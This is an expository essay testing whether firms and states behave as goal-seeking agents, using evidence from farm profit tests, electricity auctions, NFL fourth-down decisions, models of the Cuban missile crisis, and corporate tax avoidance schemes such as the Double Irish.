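Two later studies found a similar pattern. Tauer and Stefanides examined 70 New York dairy farms from 1985 to 1993. Zereyesus, Featherstone and Langemeier, in *Farm Level Nonparametric Analysis of Profit Maximization Behavior with Measurement Error*, tested 377 Kansas farms from 1988 to 2007. The table gives the average number of violations per farm.

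| Farms | All comparisons | With later years | With earlier years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kansas, 1973–1990 | 158.6 of 306 | 96.7 of 153 | 61.9 of 153 |
| Kansas, 1988–2007 | 191.5 of 380 | 118.6 of 190 | 72.9 of 190 |
| New York dairy, 1985–1993 | 36.6 of 72 | 24.8 of 36 | 11.8 of 36 |

In all three studies, farms failed almost exactly half of the comparisons. Steady technical progress can't fully explain this, because farms also failed at least a third of the comparisons with earlier years. When Tauer and Stefanides estimated how fast the dairy farms' technology had improved and corrected for it, the number of failures hardly changed.

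A better explanation is that one year's plan is often better than another's. If relative prices barely change between two years, the plan that earns more at one year's prices also earns more at the other's. One of the two comparisons then fails and the other passes, whatever the farmer was trying to do. Progress can make one plan better, and so can the weather, because the accounts record the actual harvest, which may differ from the planned one.

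A single violation in a pair of years is weak evidence about a firm's motives. Two violations, as in the bakery's case, are stronger evidence against profit maximization, because no ranking of the years from bad to good can explain them. In the better year, the firm could have copied its plan from the worse one, so a profit maximizer would have earned at least as much as that plan would have. A pair with no violations passes the test, because each plan was the more profitable one at the prices the firm faced when it used it.

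The published averages can be used to calculate how many more pairs had two violations than had none, though not how many pairs fell into each group. If every pair had exactly one violation, a Kansas farm in the first study would have had 153. The actual average was 158.6, so farms had on average about six more pairs with two violations than with none. The other two studies show smaller differences in the same direction, of 1.5 and 0.6 pairs. A farm that adjusted its plans well to changing prices should have many pairs with no violations and hardly any with two.

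This counts against the idea that farms tracked each year's prices closely. It is weaker evidence about what farmers wanted, because a year can be good for wheat and bad for cattle, and two such years can produce a double violation even if the farmer made no mistake. Tauer and Stefanides also found that older and better-educated farmers chose somewhat more profitable plans, though the farms' recorded characteristics explained very little of the variation. If education helps, some of the shortfall probably reflects farmers' ability rather than their goals.

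### Are farms better at saving money than at making it?

The Kansas farms did much better on the cost test. On average they violated 22.9 of 81.2 comparisons and could have saved 11% of their costs. Of the 289 farms, 118 were within 10% of minimum cost, and the number rose to 151 when Featherstone and colleagues allowed for technical progress. Tauer (1995), in *Do New York Dairy Farmers Maximize Profits or Minimize Costs?*, found a similar result for 49 dairy farms over eleven years, with more than half of the observations within 10% of minimum cost.

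Featherstone and colleagues conclude that these farmers seem to have a stronger motive to minimize costs than to maximize profits. But a 10% limit is much easier to meet for costs than for profits. Suppose a farm takes in $100 and spends $90, for a profit of $10. If it could have produced the same output for $85, it overspent by $5. That is 5.6% of its costs, so it passes the cost test, but 50% of its profit, so it fails the profit test.

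The violation counts avoid this problem and show a smaller gap. When the researchers allowed for technical progress, the average farm violated 35% of its cost comparisons and 40% of its profit comparisons. Some of the difference may also come from risk, because a farmer knows what fertilizer costs when buying it but can't yet know how large the harvest will be or what it will sell for.

Not all farmers keep their costs this close to the minimum. Featherstone and colleagues found no Kansas farm whose average overspending exceeded 30%, but they cite a 1993 study by Ray and Bhadra in which 90 of 149 Indian farms overspent by more than that.

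### Bad records, bad weather and unknown prices

A firm can fail the WAPM because of errors in its recorded data. Varian proposed a way to check for this in 1985, and Zereyesus and colleagues applied it to their Kansas farms. They found the smallest changes to each farm's recorded quantities that would let it pass, then calculated how large the standard error of the records would have to be for errors of that size to be plausible. With every quantity scaled to an average of 1, the necessary standard error was 0.227 for the typical farm, or 0.109 when the test allowed for technical progress.

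Farm accounts are unlikely to be routinely wrong by 23%. An error of 11% is more plausible, because the researchers calculated most quantities by dividing each farm's spending by a price index that was the same for all farms. A farm that paid extra for better seed would therefore appear to have bought more seed.

In a study of whole American states, Lim and Shumway found that an error of about 3% was enough to reconcile the data with profit maximization in nearly every state. If every farm maximized profit at given prices, the state totals would pass as well, as with the two flour mills. But the totals can also pass because the farms' mistakes cancel out, and a hailstorm that ruins one farm's year barely affects the total for Kansas. The result therefore doesn't show that states are better maximizers than their farms.

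In *Application of the Adjusted Weak Axiom of Profit Maximization*, Dooley, Shadbolt and colleagues (2017) used a narrower comparison on 817 New Zealand dairy farms. They checked whether each farm earned more than its "passive" profit, which is what it would have earned at this year's prices by repeating last year's plan. New Zealand exports nearly all of its milk products, so its farmers face volatile world prices and have good reason to keep adjusting their plans.

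Across 1,785 pairs of consecutive years, the farms beat their passive profit less often than chance would predict. They beat it significantly more often than chance in two of the five annual comparisons and significantly less often in two others. Hundreds of farmers are unlikely to have become worse at business in the same year and then recovered, so the differences between years probably had a cause that the farms shared.

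Dooley and colleagues point to the weather. New Zealand cows live mainly on pasture, which doesn't appear in the accounts because nobody buys it. In a drought the grass fails, so the farmer buys feed and gets less milk. The accounts show only that the farmer spent more and produced less. The passive profit is also an unfair comparison in such a year, because last year's plan relied on last year's grass.

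Dasgupta gives a simpler example of a missing factor. A factory produces more at weekends because electricity is cheaper then. To an observer who doesn't know about the discount, the factory will seem to choose two different outputs at the same prices, and one will look less profitable than the other.

The New Zealand farmers also had to decide before they knew their prices, because their dairy company announces a forecast milk price at the start of the season and settles the final price 16 months later. Cherchye, Kuosmanen and Post (2001), in *Non-Parametric Production Analysis under Alternative Price Conditions*, argue that the standard test can wrongly reject profit maximization in such cases. In one of their alternatives, the tester states the range of prices the firm might have faced, and the firm fails only if some other plan would have earned more at every price in that range.

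The bakery passes this version of the test if flour could have cost anything from £1 to £1.50 when it planned each year's baking. The larger plan is more profitable than the smaller one at £1 but less profitable at £1.50, so neither choice was clearly a mistake.

When prices are uncertain, a firm may also have a goal other than maximizing expected profit. If the two flour prices are equally likely, the larger plan earns £5.50 on average and the smaller one £5, but the smaller one never earns less than £2. A cautious owner might choose the smaller plan every year. That owner is still clearly pursuing profit, but accepts a lower average in return for less risk.

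Dasgupta's main result concerns firms whose choices are partly random. Such a firm may constantly violate the WAPM, for instance by using a more profitable plan on some days than on others at the same prices. Suppose that when prices change, the firm moves away from a group of plans only in favour of plans that earn more at the new prices. Dasgupta proves that a higher price for bread then never lowers the chance that the firm will make at least a given number of loaves. So a firm that fails every test of exact maximization can still respond to price changes in the same direction as a profit maximizer.

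### Firms that can move the price

The WAPM also assumes that the firm can sell as much as it likes at the going price. Suppose the bakery is the only one in town. In year 1 it could have made 14 loaves instead of 10, but it might have had to lower its price to sell them all. At a price below about £1.86, making 14 loaves would have earned less than the £8 profit the bakery actually made. A firm with market power can therefore fail the test by choosing the more profitable plan.

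Cement makers are in a similar position, and Chambers and Rehbeck chose their industry because they expected it to fail the test. A few firms account for much of American output, and prices differ between regions. The data cover 118 firms from 1993 to 1998 but give only industry totals for cement, limestone, fuel, labour and the other inputs. The test therefore checks whether the totals could be divided among the firms so that every firm passes. If they can't, it calculates the smallest total profit the firms must have given up. The table shows this loss over the whole period, in 1996 dollars, under four sets of assumptions.

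| | Firms never make a loss | Firms may make losses |
|---|---|---|
| Technology stays the same | $755.1 million | $348.0 million |
| Technology may improve | $109.0 million | None |

Chambers and Rehbeck prefer the first figure because the industry updated only six kilns in those years and because they expect a firm to shut down if it can't make a profit. The loss is about $1.1 million per firm per year.

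The result depends heavily on these assumptions, since the same data can show a loss of $755 million or none. Even the largest figure is evidence only against the combined claim that firms maximize profit *and* take the price as given. A cement maker could be maximizing profit and still add to the measured loss, either by holding back output to keep its price high or by selling in a region where cement cost more than the national average used in the test.

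If firms influence the price, the tester needs a model of how they respond to each other. *Revealed Preference Tests of the Cournot Model* (Carvajal, Deb and colleagues, 2013) uses the simplest one, in which each producer picks its most profitable output given what the others produce. The two flour mills each chose to produce 4 tonnes in this way. The test requires only the market price and each producer's output.

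The test relies on a relationship between producers' margins and sales that must hold every month. When a producer sells one more barrel, it gains the price minus the cost of producing that barrel (its margin), but it also slightly lowers the price of all its other barrels. At its most profitable output, the margin equals the loss from the lower price. That loss is proportional to how much the producer sells, so a producer that sells half as much as another must have half the margin.

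Suppose two producers sell 60 and 110 barrels in one month, when the price is 4, and 50 and 100 barrels in a second month, when the price is 10. In the second month, the smaller producer's margin must be half the larger one's, because it sells half as much. The larger one's margin can't be more than the price of 10, so the smaller one's can't be more than 5, and its last barrel must have cost it at least 5. If extra barrels never get cheaper to produce, its sixtieth barrel in the first month also cost at least 5. But it sold that barrel for 4, which no profit maximizer in this model would do.

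Carvajal and colleagues applied the test to monthly output from 1973 to 2009 for twelve members of the Organization of the Petroleum Exporting Countries (OPEC) and seven other countries. They used small groups of countries and short periods so that changes in costs would matter less. The test rejected the model in 28% of cases for two OPEC members over three months, and in 89% for three members over six months. The corresponding rates for the other countries were 44% and 98%.

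In most OPEC members the government controls how much oil the country produces, so this is a rare case where economists have tested states for profit maximization. In the United States, Canada and the United Kingdom, by contrast, output is the sum of many private companies' decisions, and nobody chooses the national total. Treating these countries as single players may be one reason the test rejected the non-OPEC group more often.

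For the OPEC states, the rejections count against the idea that each one independently sought profit month by month, with stable costs, but the states may have sought profit in other ways. Members that agreed to cut their output together, as the two producers in the example might have done, could fail the test even if they all wanted to maximize profit. A state might also leave oil in the ground because it expects a higher price in ten years. Its true cost of selling a barrel today would then include the income it gives up by not selling that barrel later, and would change with every new forecast.

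### How easy is it to pass?

Carvajal and colleagues show that almost any data would pass their test without the assumption that extra barrels never get cheaper to produce. They also show that no data on prices and outputs could refute the idea that the producers act together as a perfect cartel. For any record, we can suppose that every country produces oil at the same tiny cost per barrel, then draw a demand curve for each month that makes the actual total what a monopolist would have chosen. OPEC may maximize its members' joint profit, but the fact that this claim fits the price and output data is not evidence for it.

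Each allowance that protects firms from unfair rejection also makes the test easier to pass. Allowing for technical progress removes half of the comparisons. Allowing for a wide range of possible prices removes more, and Cherchye and colleagues point out that with no information about prices, every firm would pass. The cement industry passes without violations only under the most lenient pair of assumptions, so that result is the weakest evidence for profit maximization.

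Some firms can easily satisfy even the standard WAPM without any interest in profit. The test compares a firm only with its own record, so a bakery that burned a third of its bread every year could pass. A firm that ignored prices and never changed its plan would always pass, because the test would be comparing identical plans, which earn the same profit at any given prices.

Suppose a bakery chose between the two plans each year by tossing a coin. In the two-year example there are four possible sequences of choices, and only the one that the actual bakery followed fails the test. The coin-tossing bakery would therefore pass three times out of four, so passing would be almost no evidence of a goal.

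A longer record makes the test much harder to pass. Suppose the record covers ten years, with flour at £1 in five of them and £1.50 in the other five. If both plans appear in it, the bakery passes only by using the better plan for each year's flour price. Only three of the 1,024 possible sequences pass, so a bakery that chose by coin toss would pass about 0.3% of the time. In one of these sequences, the bakery bakes more when flour is cheap. In the other two, it bakes the same number of loaves every year.

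## Does treating a firm or state as an agent predict better than rival models?

A bakery that never changes its production plan satisfies the Weak Axiom of Profit Maximization (WAPM), so a firm's record can fit the goal of profit even if something else produced it. Suppose a bakery chain closes a shop that has lost money for two years. We could predict the closure by assuming that the chain seeks profit, but also from a company rule to close shops after two losing years, or from the aims of an area manager whose bonus depends on average takings per shop. And if chains that keep such shops tend to go bankrupt, most surviving chains will be ones that close them, whatever their reasons.

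To tell these models apart, researchers need cases where the predictions differ. They also need evidence, other than the firm's own past plans, of which choice was most profitable. Economists have done this in a few businesses where they could measure costs or demand directly.

### The same prices in rich and poor areas

DellaVigna and Gentzkow (2017), in *Uniform Pricing in US Retail Chains*, used sales records from 2006 to 2014 for 1,365 products in 9,415 American food stores from 64 chains. For each store, they estimated the elasticity of demand, the percentage by which sales fall when the price rises by 1%. A local increase in demand for soup could raise both its price and its sales, so they relied on price changes that the chain made at the same time in other areas.

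The most profitable price is the cost of one more unit multiplied by *e*/(*e* − 1), where *e* is the elasticity. In a typical chain, *e* is about 2.81 in a store with price-sensitive customers and 2.22 in one with less price-sensitive customers. The most profitable prices are 1.55 and 1.82 times cost, so the second store should charge about 17% more than the first, but on average it charged 0.4% more. DellaVigna and Gentzkow estimate that the median chain gave up $16.1 million of profit a year, or 1.6% of its revenue.

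The chains' average prices look much more like those of a profit maximizer. If prices followed the formula exactly, a 1% rise in the best markup would go with a 1% rise in the price. The actual figure was 0.83% between chains and 0.09% between stores of the same chain.

So we can predict the price of soup in a particular store from the chain that owns it, and knowing the neighbourhood adds little. Mergers confirm this. When 114 stores changed hands in eight acquisitions, they kept much the same customers, but their prices stopped following the old chain's and began to follow the new one's.

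The agent model therefore predicts better for chains than for stores, but the evidence that it succeeds for chains is weaker than the evidence that it fails for stores. The estimate of 0.83 has a standard error of 0.23. Chains that serve richer areas may also have higher costs, in which case they would charge more even if they only added a fixed percentage to their costs.

Uniform prices could still be the most profitable policy in the long run, if customers would resent paying more than people elsewhere. DellaVigna and Gentzkow doubt that this is the main reason chains use them, because few shoppers know what groceries cost in other cities, and grocery chains that sell petrol do vary its price from place to place. They suspect managerial inertia. A former executive told them that uniform pricing was probably a missed opportunity, but perhaps one of the smaller ones. Chains that stood to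 gain more from varying their prices varied them more, as we would expect if managers seek profit but look into a decision only when enough money depends on it.

### Bidding to sell electricity

Hortaçsu and Puller (2008), in *Understanding strategic bidding in multi-unit auctions*, had data on what it cost Texas power companies to run their plants, as well as on prices. The companies sold most of their electricity through contracts, and the grid operator auctioned the remaining 2–5% to balance supply and demand. In its bid, each company stated how much it would raise or cut its output at each price. With the cost data, Hortaçsu and Puller could work out each company's most profitable bids against those its rivals actually made.

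They did this for weekday evenings from September 2001 to January 2003. A company scored 0% if it earned only what it would have earned by staying out of the auction, and 100% if it earned the maximum. The table gives the results for eight of the 35 companies, ordered by how much they would have traded with the best bids.

| Company | Trade with the best bids (megawatts) | Share of possible gain |
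|---|---|---|
| Reliant | 507 | 79% |
| TXU | 441 | 39% |
| Calpine | 408 | 37% |
| Guadalupe | 396 | 6% |
| Central Power and Light | 352 | 8% |
| City of Bryan | 56 | 45% |
| South Texas Electric Cooperative | 44 | 3% |
| Brownsville | 42 | 50% |

Larger companies did better on average, but only Reliant came near the maximum, and two small city utilities beat TXU, the second-largest seller. Most of the others asked such high prices for extra power that they rarely sold any. Companies outside the top six took part in 31% of the auctions, although doing so would have been profitable in 89%. For many of them, predicting that they will stay out of an auction is more accurate than predicting that they will maximize their profit from it.

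Nearly perfect bids were easy to find. A company that assumed its rivals would repeat their bids from three days earlier could have gained $1,193 an hour on average, compared with $1,204 for perfect bids. But one trader estimated that a basic trading desk cost $3 million to set up and $1 million a year to run, or $114 an hour in running costs alone. The city of Denton could have gained only $31 an hour from perfect bidding, so ignoring the auction was probably its most profitable policy. The cost of a trading desk is a less convincing explanation for Guadalupe, which gave up more than $2,200 in each of the evening hours studied.

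Differences in goals don't seem to explain the scores. After adjusting for size, city-owned utilities, which have no shareholders to please, did about as well as investor-owned ones.

*Does Strategic Ability Affect Efficiency?* (Hortaçsu, Luco and colleagues, 2019), a later study of the same market, compared two models of how companies bid. In the first, every company makes its best reply to its rivals. The second is a *cognitive hierarchy*, in which a level-0 company doesn't think about its rivals and bids to stay out of the auction. A level-1 company assumes its rivals are at level 0 and makes its best reply to them, and companies at each higher level assume their rivals are spread over the levels below. In the hierarchy model, the smallest company had about a 50% chance of being at level 0.

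The researchers tested the hierarchy on a two-month shutdown of a nuclear plant, which gave the remaining sellers more influence over the price. They fitted the hierarchy to data from the other months and used it to predict profits during the shutdown. Its predictions were better than those of the best-reply model. Only the companies it ranked as more sophisticated adjusted their bids to the shutdown.

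The model that predicts best assumes that every company above level 0 seeks profit, but that most of them understand their rivals poorly. It predicts what level-0 companies do from habit alone. The comparison is therefore stronger evidence against perfect rationality than against the goal of profit.

### Fourth down

In *Do Firms Maximize?*, Romer (2005) studied a decision that the agent model should have predicted easily, because a professional American football team has little reason to want anything but to win. A team has four attempts, called downs, to advance ten yards. On the fourth, it can kick the ball, either to try for three points or to make its opponents start farther back. It can also "go for it" and try to gain the remaining yards, but if it fails, the opponents get the ball where the play ended.

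The head coaches who make this choice earned about $3 million a year, and more than a fifth were replaced each year. Romer used 732 National Football League (NFL) games from 1998 to 2000 to estimate the value in points of each field position, counting what both teams later score. This let him compare the two choices for every fourth down in the first quarter, when a team can treat each point as equally valuable.

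For example, a team two yards from the goal line is almost certain to score three points by kicking. Trying for a touchdown has about three chances in seven of scoring seven points, which is also three points on average. But a failed attempt leaves the opponents next to their own goal line, so trying for the touchdown gives the team a chance of winning about 3 percentage points higher than kicking does. Teams kicked all nine times they were in this position.

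The table gives the totals for the whole field.

| | Team kicked | Team went for it |
|---|---|---|
| Kicking was better | 1,595 | 9 |
| Going for it was better | 959 | 109 |

Assuming that teams choose whatever is most likely to win would have predicted 64% of fourth-down decisions correctly, while always predicting a kick would have been right 96% of the time. But as with the bakery's thousand decisions, the best description combines the habit with the goal, because 109 of the 118 attempts came when going for it was the better choice. A forecaster who gave every fourth down the same 4.4% chance of an attempt would average a log score of −0.18. Using 10.2% when Romer's analysis favoured going for it and 0.6% when it didn't would raise the average to −0.15.

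Another rival model is that coaches act in their own interests. A failed fourth-down attempt makes the coach look responsible for a defeat, while a kick seldom does. *What was lost?* cites a study of college football in which coaches became more cautious as they became more likely to be fired. The paper itself found that NFL teams went for it no more often in 2016 than in 2004, despite the publicity Romer's work received, and estimated that a bolder strategy would have won each team about 0.4 more games a year.

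Coaches have since become bolder. Fox Sports counts 463 fourth-down attempts in the 1994 season, 451 in 2014 and 766 in 2024, an increase of about 60% per game over the last decade. A forecast based on the coaches' past habits would have missed this change. The change suggests that many coaches had wanted to win all along and had misjudged the odds. But a coach who cared mainly about keeping his job would also have become bolder once owners and commentators stopped blaming coaches for failed attempts, so the change doesn't show which of the two motives explains the earlier caution.

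### Selection without choice

Economists have argued that firms would behave like maximizers even if nobody in them could calculate. In 1950 Armen Alchian illustrated this with thousands of travellers leaving Chicago on randomly chosen roads, only one of which had petrol stations. Before long, the only people still moving would be on that road, and an observer might praise their foresight. If the petrol stations were on a different road, the remaining traffic would be there instead, although no traveller had changed route. Alchian thought that profit similarly determined which firms survived.

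In 1962 Gary Becker showed that limited budgets can have a similar effect without eliminating anyone. Suppose many shoppers each have £12 and divide it between bread and cheese at random. On average they spend £6 on bread, which buys six loaves at £1 each and three at £2. Total demand falls when the price rises, as standard theory predicts, even though the shoppers have no preferences. Becker applied the same reasoning to firms, which can't go on spending more than they take in. The random traders in the laboratory markets came close to the best allocation in much the same way.

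Maximizer-like behaviour in a whole industry is poor evidence about the firms in it. Suppose three bakeries use 600, 900 and 1,200 grams of flour per loaf and never change their recipes. Each can afford up to £1 of flour per loaf. When flour costs 80p a kilo, all three survive. When it rises to £1, the third bakery needs £1.20 of flour per loaf and closes. If they all bake the same number of loaves, the industry's average falls from 900 to 750 grams. Someone who saw only the average could conclude that bakers had responded to the price by using less flour.

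Records of individual firms would help distinguish choice from selection, because under pure selection the average changes only when firms enter, leave, grow or shrink. Timing would help too. If the government announces in March that it will tax flour from the following January, a firm that chooses can change its recipe in the summer, while selection can't begin until some firm has lost money.

The clearest test is a wholly new situation, because selection preserves only methods that have already worked. The first time the landlord asks for another £40,000, a chain that pursues profit can work out a response, while a chain that merely survived with good habits will respond well only by luck.

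The evidence is mixed. In Texas, the more sophisticated companies adjusted to the nuclear shutdown within two months, too quickly for bankruptcies to explain it. Others took much longer. Kasberger and Woodward (2025) report that an equilibrium model could explain the bids in a British electricity market only three to four years after it was deregulated. Either trial and error or the gradual replacement of bad bidders by good ones would cause such a delay.

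Football teams don't go bankrupt when they kick too often, but coaches do lose their jobs, so replacing cautious coaches with bold ones could explain some of the change since 2014. It can't explain the change at the Los Angeles Rams, because Sean McVay coached them from 2017 through 2025. The team's article *Why Sean McVay has been more aggressive than ever on fourth downs* reports that the Rams went for it in less than 30% of the clear cases from 2017 to 2024 and in just under 60% in the 2025 season.

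Selection is much weaker among states than among firms, because very few states have disappeared since 1945. So the main rivals to the agent model of a state are models that explain its behavior by habit or by the aims of people inside it.

### Three models of the Cuban missile crisis

Graham Allison compared these rival models in a 1969 article and in his book *Essence of Decision* (1971). Both are about the crisis of October 1962, when American spy planes photographed Soviet nuclear missile sites under construction in Cuba. Allison's first model treats a state as a single actor that picks the best means to its ends. The second treats a state's actions as the output of large organizations that follow routines, and the third treats them as the result of bargaining among officials who want different things.

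The models are good at explaining different facts. If the Soviet Union was a single actor, it might have put missiles in Cuba to catch up with the larger American nuclear force or to protect an ally. But a single actor trying to surprise the Americans should have hidden the sites, and the Soviet crews did little to camouflage them. Allison's second model explains this by routine, since the crews built the sites as they would have at home, without camouflage. The third model is most useful for explaining the American response. Some of President Kennedy's advisers wanted air strikes and others wanted diplomacy, and the naval blockade was an option enough of them could support.

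All of these are explanations of past events. In the 1969 article, Allison also applied the models to the Vietnam War, which was still going on, and asked when North Vietnam would surrender.

| Model | When a losing state gives up |
|---|---|
| Single actor | When the expected cost of fighting on exceeds the expected gain |
| Organizational routine | Later than that, because organizations are slow to measure and report their own failure |
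| Internal bargaining | When power shifts to leaders who already opposed the war |

These predictions imply different policies. In the first model, bombing brings surrender closer by making the war more damaging to North Vietnam. In the third, it does so only if it strengthens the leaders in Hanoi who favor surrender. But North Vietnam never surrendered. It signed a peace agreement in 1973 and conquered the South in 1975. Since none of the predictions included a date, none was clearly wrong.

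Jonathan Bendor and Thomas Hammond criticized all three of Allison's models in 1992. They argued that his single actor was too simple, because a rational state would consider how its opponents would respond. They also denied that routines must make behaviour simple or predictable. A ministry that can switch each of ten routines on or off has 1,024 possible responses. They thought the bargaining model had so many variables that it could fit almost any outcome. It also left out hierarchy, since a president can overrule or dismiss the people he is supposed to be bargaining with.

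Their criticism of the first model matters most for comparing predictions, because rival models can easily outperform a weak version of the agent model. But even a good version has to assign the agent the right beliefs and desires. In September 1962, an American intelligence estimate concluded that the Soviet Union probably wouldn't put nuclear missiles in Cuba, because this would be too risky and out of keeping with its past practice. John McCone, the director of the CIA, expected the missiles because he thought the Soviet Union wouldn't have sent so many anti-aircraft missiles to Cuba unless it had something valuable to protect. Both forecasts treated the Soviet Union as a rational agent, but they differed on how much risk it would accept.

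### Forecasts with a score

In *The War Trap* (1981), the political scientist Bruce Bueno de Mesquita treated each state as if one strong leader decided on war by comparing expected utilities. He found that states that started wars had usually stood to gain by his measure. But many states that stood to gain stayed at peace, so the measure was much better at ruling wars out than at predicting them.

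His later forecasting model replaces the single actor with the people and groups that have a stake in a decision. Experts list them and estimate what each wants, how much influence it has and how much it cares. A computer then simulates rounds of bargaining among them. In 1984 he used this method to predict that Ali Khamenei and Akbar Hashemi Rafsanjani would lead Iran after Ayatollah Khomeini, and they did when Khomeini died in 1989.

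The best-known accuracy figure for the model comes from Stanley Feder, a CIA analyst, who reported that its forecasts were accurate about 90% of the time. He said the agency's traditional analysis was also accurate about 90% of the time, but the model predicted the exact outcome about twice as often.

There is good reason to be careful with these figures, because Bueno de Mesquita's company sold the forecasts, Feder worked for a customer, and outsiders couldn't check most of the predictions or the software. The forecasts' accuracy may also come mostly from the experts' estimates rather than the simulated bargaining. Suppose three ministers want to cut a tariff by 0%, 40% and 100%, and an expert gives their views weights of 50, 30 and 40. The weighted average is a cut of 43%, which anyone can calculate without simulating any bargaining.

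*The European Union Decides*, a 2006 book from a European research project, tested how much modelling the bargaining adds. It applied several models to the same expert estimates for 162 disputed points in European laws. A weighted average of this kind did about as well as the best model and better than many complicated ones. So insiders' aims help predict what governments decide, but there is less evidence that elaborate theories of how insiders bargain predict better than a simple average.

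Predicting from habit is a strong rival here too. Philip Tetlock collected forecasts of political and economic events from 284 experts. He reported in 2005 that simple statistical rules, which projected recent trends forward, were more accurate than the experts. He didn't test the unitary-actor model separately, but anyone who claims that a state's goals explain its behaviour should predict it more accurately than these rules do.

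### Where the agent model has won

Treating an institution as an agent has predicted best where the stakes were high, feedback was frequent, success had a single measure, and one person or team was in control. Reliant met all four conditions when it bid. It had more to gain from the auction than any other company, could bid again every hour, could measure its success in dollars, and had one trading desk prepare its bids. A food retail chain has central control and a measure of success, but it gets no feedback on prices it has never tried.

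Football coaches also seem to meet the conditions, yet they made the wrong choice for decades. They got frequent feedback but could learn very little from it about this decision. From the two-yard line, going for it adds 3 percentage points to the chance of winning. A coach would need the results of about 2,200 games with each choice for a difference that small to reach twice its standard error, and a team now plays 17 games in a regular season. Coaches could learn the right choice only from someone who had pooled the records of many teams.

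Governments rarely meet all four conditions. During the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, the stakes were extremely high and each side had a leader who could make the final decision. But neither government had experience of a similar crisis or a single measure of success. A central bank with an inflation target comes closer to meeting them, though it may wait two years to see the effects of a decision.

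## Do firms keep pursuing a goal when a route is closed? Tax avoidance and regulatory arbitrage

Corporate tax planning meets most of the conditions under which treating a firm as an agent predicted its behavior well. A lot of money is at stake, success is easy to measure, and in a large company one department usually handles it. Governments also keep closing the schemes companies use, which creates the new situations needed to tell whether a firm is pursuing a goal or repeating a habit.

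### The blocked-route test

The blocked-route test checks whether a system finds another way to the same end when somebody closes the way it was using. Suppose a scheme brings a firm's tax rate down to 10%. Parliament bans the scheme, and a firm that merely obeyed the ban would pay 25%. If the firm used the scheme out of habit, it will stop and pay 25%. If it wants a low tax bill, it will look for something else. A firm that settles at 13% has recovered

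(25 − 13)/(25 − 10) = 80%

of the saving.

The new arrangement may also have costs. If lawyers' fees come to 2% of profit, the firm has recovered only 67%. The firm must also have reached 13% through its own actions, not because Parliament cut everybody's rate to 13% in the same budget. Researchers therefore need to check what happened over the same period to similar firms that never used the scheme.

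A low score is harder to interpret, because the firm may have no other route, or none that saves more than it costs. A tax cut can also remove the reason to avoid tax. If the ordinary rate fell from 25% to 11%, a firm that dropped its scheme would lose a saving of only one percentage point, so we would learn little from its decision about how much it wants to pay less tax.

### How much profit companies shift

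Multinational companies can lower their tax by booking profit in countries with low rates. Tørsløv, Wier and Zucman (2022), in *The Missing Profits of Nations*, estimated how much profit they shift by comparing foreign-owned and local companies in the same tax haven. In Ireland in 2015, foreign-owned companies made about €8 of profit for every €1 they paid in wages, while local companies made about 50 cents. At those ratios, foreign-owned companies with a wage bill of €10 billion would report €80 billion of profit, while local companies with the same wage bill would report €5 billion. The method counts the €75 billion difference as shifted profit.

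By this method, companies shifted $616 billion to havens in 2015, or 36% of the profit they booked outside their home countries. Gidron, Wier and Zucman, in *Global profit shifting, 1975–2023*, put the 2023 figure at $1,038 billion, or 34%.

Blouin and Robinson (2020), in *Double counting accounting*, dispute estimates of this size. They argue that researchers have misread American data in a way that counts some profits twice. Suppose a Dutch holding company owns a German factory that earns €10 million. The €10 million can appear in the data once in Germany and again as the holding company's income from its subsidiary. Havens have many holding companies, so the error makes havens look more profitable than they are. Gidron and colleagues reply that their own sources, mainly national accounts, don't have this problem.

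Tax returns suggest that Blouin and Robinson's correction may go too far. They estimated that the United States lost $33 billion of taxable profit in 2012. Samarakoon (2023), in *The Effect of the Closure of the Double Irish Arrangement*, found that about five times as much passed through a single scheme that year. Both figures can be right only if much of that profit would otherwise have gone to countries other than the United States, but Samarakoon assumes that it would not have gone to those countries.

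The Tax Foundation, an American think tank, disputes the interpretation more than the total. It notes that in Zucman's figures, European countries lose an average of 12.2% of their corporate tax to profit shifting, but only 3% to havens outside the European Union. It regards most of the shifting as ordinary tax competition between developed countries. For the blocked-route test, profit moved to Ireland counts the same as profit moved to Bermuda, as long as the company moved it to save tax.

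The trend since 2015 is more relevant to the test than the total. That year, the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose members are mostly rich countries, agreed a package of rules to close common tax avoidance schemes. Two years later, the United States reduced the reward for shifting profits abroad. Before 2018, according to Armitage and Perez (2026) in *Financier Worldwide Indepth Features Global Tax 2026*, American companies paid 35% on profits at home and nothing on profits they kept abroad. They now generally pay 21% at home and at least 14% abroad, so the gap has shrunk from 35 percentage points to at most 7.

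Gidron and colleagues found that American groups shifted over half of their foreign profits in 2018 and 41% in 2023. Among other groups, which faced stricter rules but no such change in their reward for shifting profits, the share rose from 27% to 31%. We would expect this from companies that want to pay less tax and can find new ways to do it. But these are totals, and they would look the same if the companies that shifted most had grown faster. We need to follow one scheme to see whether the same companies changed their methods.

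### How the Double Irish worked

Suppose an American software company sells €100 million of licences in Germany. Under the Double Irish, it would arrange the sale as follows.

1. The American parent agrees to share the cost of developing the software with an Irish subsidiary, which we can call Holding. In return, Holding gets the right to sell the software outside the United States.
2. Holding licenses the software to its own Irish subsidiary, Sales, which sells it to the German customers.
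3. Sales pays Holding a royalty of €90 million. That leaves Sales with a profit of €10 million, on which it pays Irish tax of 12.5%, or €1.25 million.
4. Holding's managers run it from Bermuda. Irish law at the time let a company be resident where its managers were, so Holding owed its tax in Bermuda, which had no corporate income tax.
5. American rules let the parent treat Sales as part of Holding, so for American purposes the royalty didn't exist. The parent owed American tax on Holding's profit only when it brought the money home.

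The company pays €1.25 million on a sale of €100 million. Samarakoon, who had access to confidential American tax returns, found that the holding companies in such arrangements paid between 2% and 5%.

The rule in step 5 dates from 1997, when the number of Irish subsidiaries that American companies had chosen to treat this way rose from 159 to 1,991. Samarakoon identified 134 groups that probably used the Double Irish in 2014, and estimated that they passed $1.2–1.4 trillion through it between 1998 and 2018.

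### What companies did when Ireland closed it

In October 2014, Ireland announced that companies registered there would have to be resident there for tax. The rule applied to new companies from 2015 and to existing ones from 2020.

Samarakoon compared the 134 groups with 268 similar ones that didn't use the scheme. Until 2019, changes in the royalties reported in the United States did not differ significantly between the two sets. In 2020, the Double Irish groups reported $59 billion more in royalties there than the year before, while the other groups' royalties barely changed. Irish statistics show the same jump. According to *Outbound royalty payments head for €100 billion* (2021), the United States received about 10% of Ireland's outgoing royalties in the five years to 2019 and almost 80% in the year to June 2021.

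A company that wanted to pay as little tax as possible would have kept using the old scheme until its last day, provided it had a replacement ready. So although Samarakoon describes the groups as largely unreactive to the coming tax rise, the timing fits deliberate waiting better than neglect for the companies behind the jump in 2020.

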